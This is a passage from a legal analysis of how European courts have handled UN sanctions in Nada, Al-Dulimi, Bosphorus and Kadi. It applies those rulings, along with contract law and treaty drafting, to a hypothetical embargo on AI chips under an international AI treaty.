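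The resolution in the next case was more explicit, requiring states to keep people on the UN's al-Qaeda and Taliban list from entering or crossing their territory. The UN put Youssef Nada, an Italian and Egyptian national, on the list in 2001, according to the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Untangling UN Anti-Terrorism Sanctions and Human Rights*. He lived in Campione d'Italia, an Italian enclave of 1.6 square kilometres surrounded by Switzerland, so he could not leave it without breaking Swiss law.

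In *Nada v. Switzerland* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights found that Switzerland had some room to soften the ban, partly because the resolution allowed exceptions. It held that Switzerland had not taken enough account of Nada's age, health and unusual place of residence, and that Swiss courts had given him no effective remedy. Judges Bratza, Nicolaou and Yudkivska (2012) agreed with the outcome but doubted, in *Case of Nada v. Switzerland*, that the resolutions left Switzerland any such room. ECHR Blog (2012) counted seven judges with reservations about the reasoning.

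*Al-Dulimi* (2016) stretched the method further. After the invasion of Iraq, the Council ordered states to freeze the assets of senior figures in Saddam Hussein's government "without delay" and immediately transfer those assets to a fund for Iraq's development. The Council's committee listed Khalaf Al-Dulimi, whom it identified as the former head of finance for Iraq's secret services, and his Panamanian company. They had more than 200 million Swiss francs in Switzerland. The Swiss supreme court checked only that their names were on the list and that the assets were theirs.

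The Strasbourg court ruled against Switzerland by fifteen votes to two. Because the resolution did not expressly exclude judicial review, the majority read it as allowing national courts to check that a listing was not arbitrary. Switzerland could therefore have honoured both the resolution and the right to a fair hearing, and the majority again saw no need to apply Article 103.

Companies that complain only of economic loss have a harder case in Strasbourg. In *Bosphorus* (2005), Ireland had impounded an aircraft that a Turkish charter company leased from Yugoslavia's national airline, which was under UN sanctions. The court found no violation of the company's property rights, according to the Council of Europe's *Case Law of the European Court of Human Rights* (2016). A manufacturer that lost only a future sale would have an even weaker claim, because the right generally protects existing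 property. The owner of the closed data centre could at least show that it had lost the use of its building and chips.

### Do these rulings hollow out Article 103?

In a dissent in *Al-Dulimi* (European Court of Human Rights, 2016), the German judge Angelika Nussberger accused the majority of resolving a conflict by denying that it existed. The Council had ordered states to act immediately, but judicial review takes time, particularly when the evidence is secret. In *Al-Jedda* the court had expected the Council to state clearly which measures it wanted. In *Al-Dulimi* it also expected the Council to say explicitly if it wanted to exclude judicial review.

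Nussberger argued that if a Swiss judge found the listing arbitrary, Switzerland would have to either keep the money and disobey the Security Council, or transfer it anyway and make the hearing pointless. Different national courts could also reach different conclusions about the same person, which would undermine sanctions that depend on every state applying them. She would have relied on Article 103 to accept the restriction on access to a court, unless a listing was plainly arbitrary. Four judges who found a violation agreed with her that the conflict was unavoidable.

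One defence of the rulings is that the UN has no court where a listed person can challenge the evidence. The Council must act in accordance with the UN's purposes, which include respect for human rights, so it is reasonable to assume it did not mean to abolish basic safeguards. Solène Guggisberg considers *Nada* both a protection for individuals and a workable way to reconcile different bodies of international law. Pressure from courts may also have improved the UN's procedures. In 2009, the year after the first *Kadi* judgment, the Council created an ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the al-Qaeda list.

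This defence is persuasive for *Al-Jedda*, where Britain had a real choice. In *Al-Dulimi*, Nussberger has the better reading of the text, at least on the transfer of the money. A government can freeze an account at once and hold a hearing later, but it cannot transfer the money immediately if it must first wait for a judge.

The rulings are less of a threat to a chip embargo than to a sanctions list. They rest on a presumption about human rights, and none of the courts let a trade agreement override a Council decision. A ban on sales to every buyer in C would require few findings about individual buyers. If the Council instead named companies suspected of training dangerous models, each company could demand the evidence against it.

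### What happens to the contract

A Security Council embargo affects the order for 50,000 chips mainly through the national law that makes delivery illegal, even if Article 103 itself covers contracts, as some lawyers think. When a resolution applies regardless of existing contracts, A cannot exempt an order just because the parties signed it before the embargo.

The Council can also bar claims for non-delivery, as it did for Iraq. The EU implemented that bar through a 1992 regulation, which courts in its member states had to apply directly. In resolution 883 (1993), the Council required all states to block Libyan claims over contracts affected by the Lockerbie sanctions. It left that clause in place when it lifted the sanctions in 2003, so a Libyan buyer could not wait for the embargo to end and then sue.

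If an AI treaty had no such clause, the buyer in C would have ordinary contract claims. Suppose it had paid a $300 million deposit and then spent an extra $150 million on substitute chips.

| Situation | Deposit of $300 million | Extra cost of $150 million |
|---|---|---|
| Council embargo with a bar on claims | Probably barred | Barred |
| Council embargo without a bar | Usually recoverable, unless sanctions also block payment | Usually not recoverable |
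| AI treaty and a national export ban | Usually recoverable | Recoverable if the manufacturer accepted the risk of a refused licence |

Many international sales fall under the 1980 UN convention on contracts for the sale of goods. The convention excuses a seller from damages if an obstacle beyond its control prevented delivery and the seller could not reasonably have been expected to take that obstacle into account when it signed. A manufacturer that signed before A joined the AI treaty would have a good defence. One that signed afterwards should have expected a refusal and made the contract conditional on a licence. The convention also lets a buyer that cancels the contract recover what it has paid.

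American sales law is more favorable to the seller. The Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every US state has adopted, can excuse a seller that obeyed a government order in good faith, even if the order later proves invalid.

The place where the buyer sues may matter as much as the terms of the contract. In 1982 a court in The Hague ordered Sensor, the Dutch subsidiary of an American company, to deliver seismic equipment bound for the Soviet Union despite an American embargo. It did not accept that the United States could regulate the Dutch company's sale. A court in C could likewise disregard an export ban that rested on a treaty C had rejected, and let the buyer seize the manufacturer's property in C. If the Security Council had ordered the ban, C would have a Charter duty to stop the claim, though its courts might still not apply that duty.

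### What drafters can do

Parties to an AI treaty should pass the necessary laws before the treaty takes effect. An implementing statute could set penalties, protect sellers who comply from claims for damages, and require officials to refuse any export the Technical Body had not authorised. It could also provide that a later statute overrides these rules only if it does so expressly. A legislature could still override them deliberately, but the provision would help a court interpret an ambiguous law.

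A general power to carry out Security Council decisions may not be enough to authorise severe measures. Britain's UN Act of 1946 lets the government make orders to carry out Council decisions under Article 41. In *Ahmed v. HM Treasury* (2010), the UK Supreme Court struck down asset freezes made under the act because its broad wording did not authorise such severe interference with basic rights. Parliament restored many of the freezes two weeks later through an emergency statute. A government that may need to close a data centre would do better to ask the legislature for that power in advance.

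If a treaty or resolution leads to a list of banned companies, each company should receive the reasons promptly and have a chance to answer them before an independent court. Warning a company in advance would be unwise if it could move its chips before the ban took effect. The evidence may come from another country's intelligence service, so the state that proposes a listing should agree to let reviewing judges see it in confidence. Otherwise A could lose in court because it cannot support the allegations, as happened to the EU in 2013.

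If a resolution lets governments grant exceptions, a court can hold that A should have granted one, as the Strasbourg judges did in *Nada*. Removing every exception would strengthen A's claim that it had no choice, but would also block harmless sales, such as chips for a hospital. Drafters could instead have an international committee decide on exceptions using published criteria, and require governments to follow its decisions.

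The Security Council could expressly prohibit national courts from reviewing a listing. The European Court of Human Rights would then have to address the conflict it has avoided between the Charter and the European Convention on Human Rights. The EU's Court of Justice would probably still annul the EU measure implementing the listing, because its ruling in *Kadi* depended on the EU's own constitutional principles, not on how it read the resolution.
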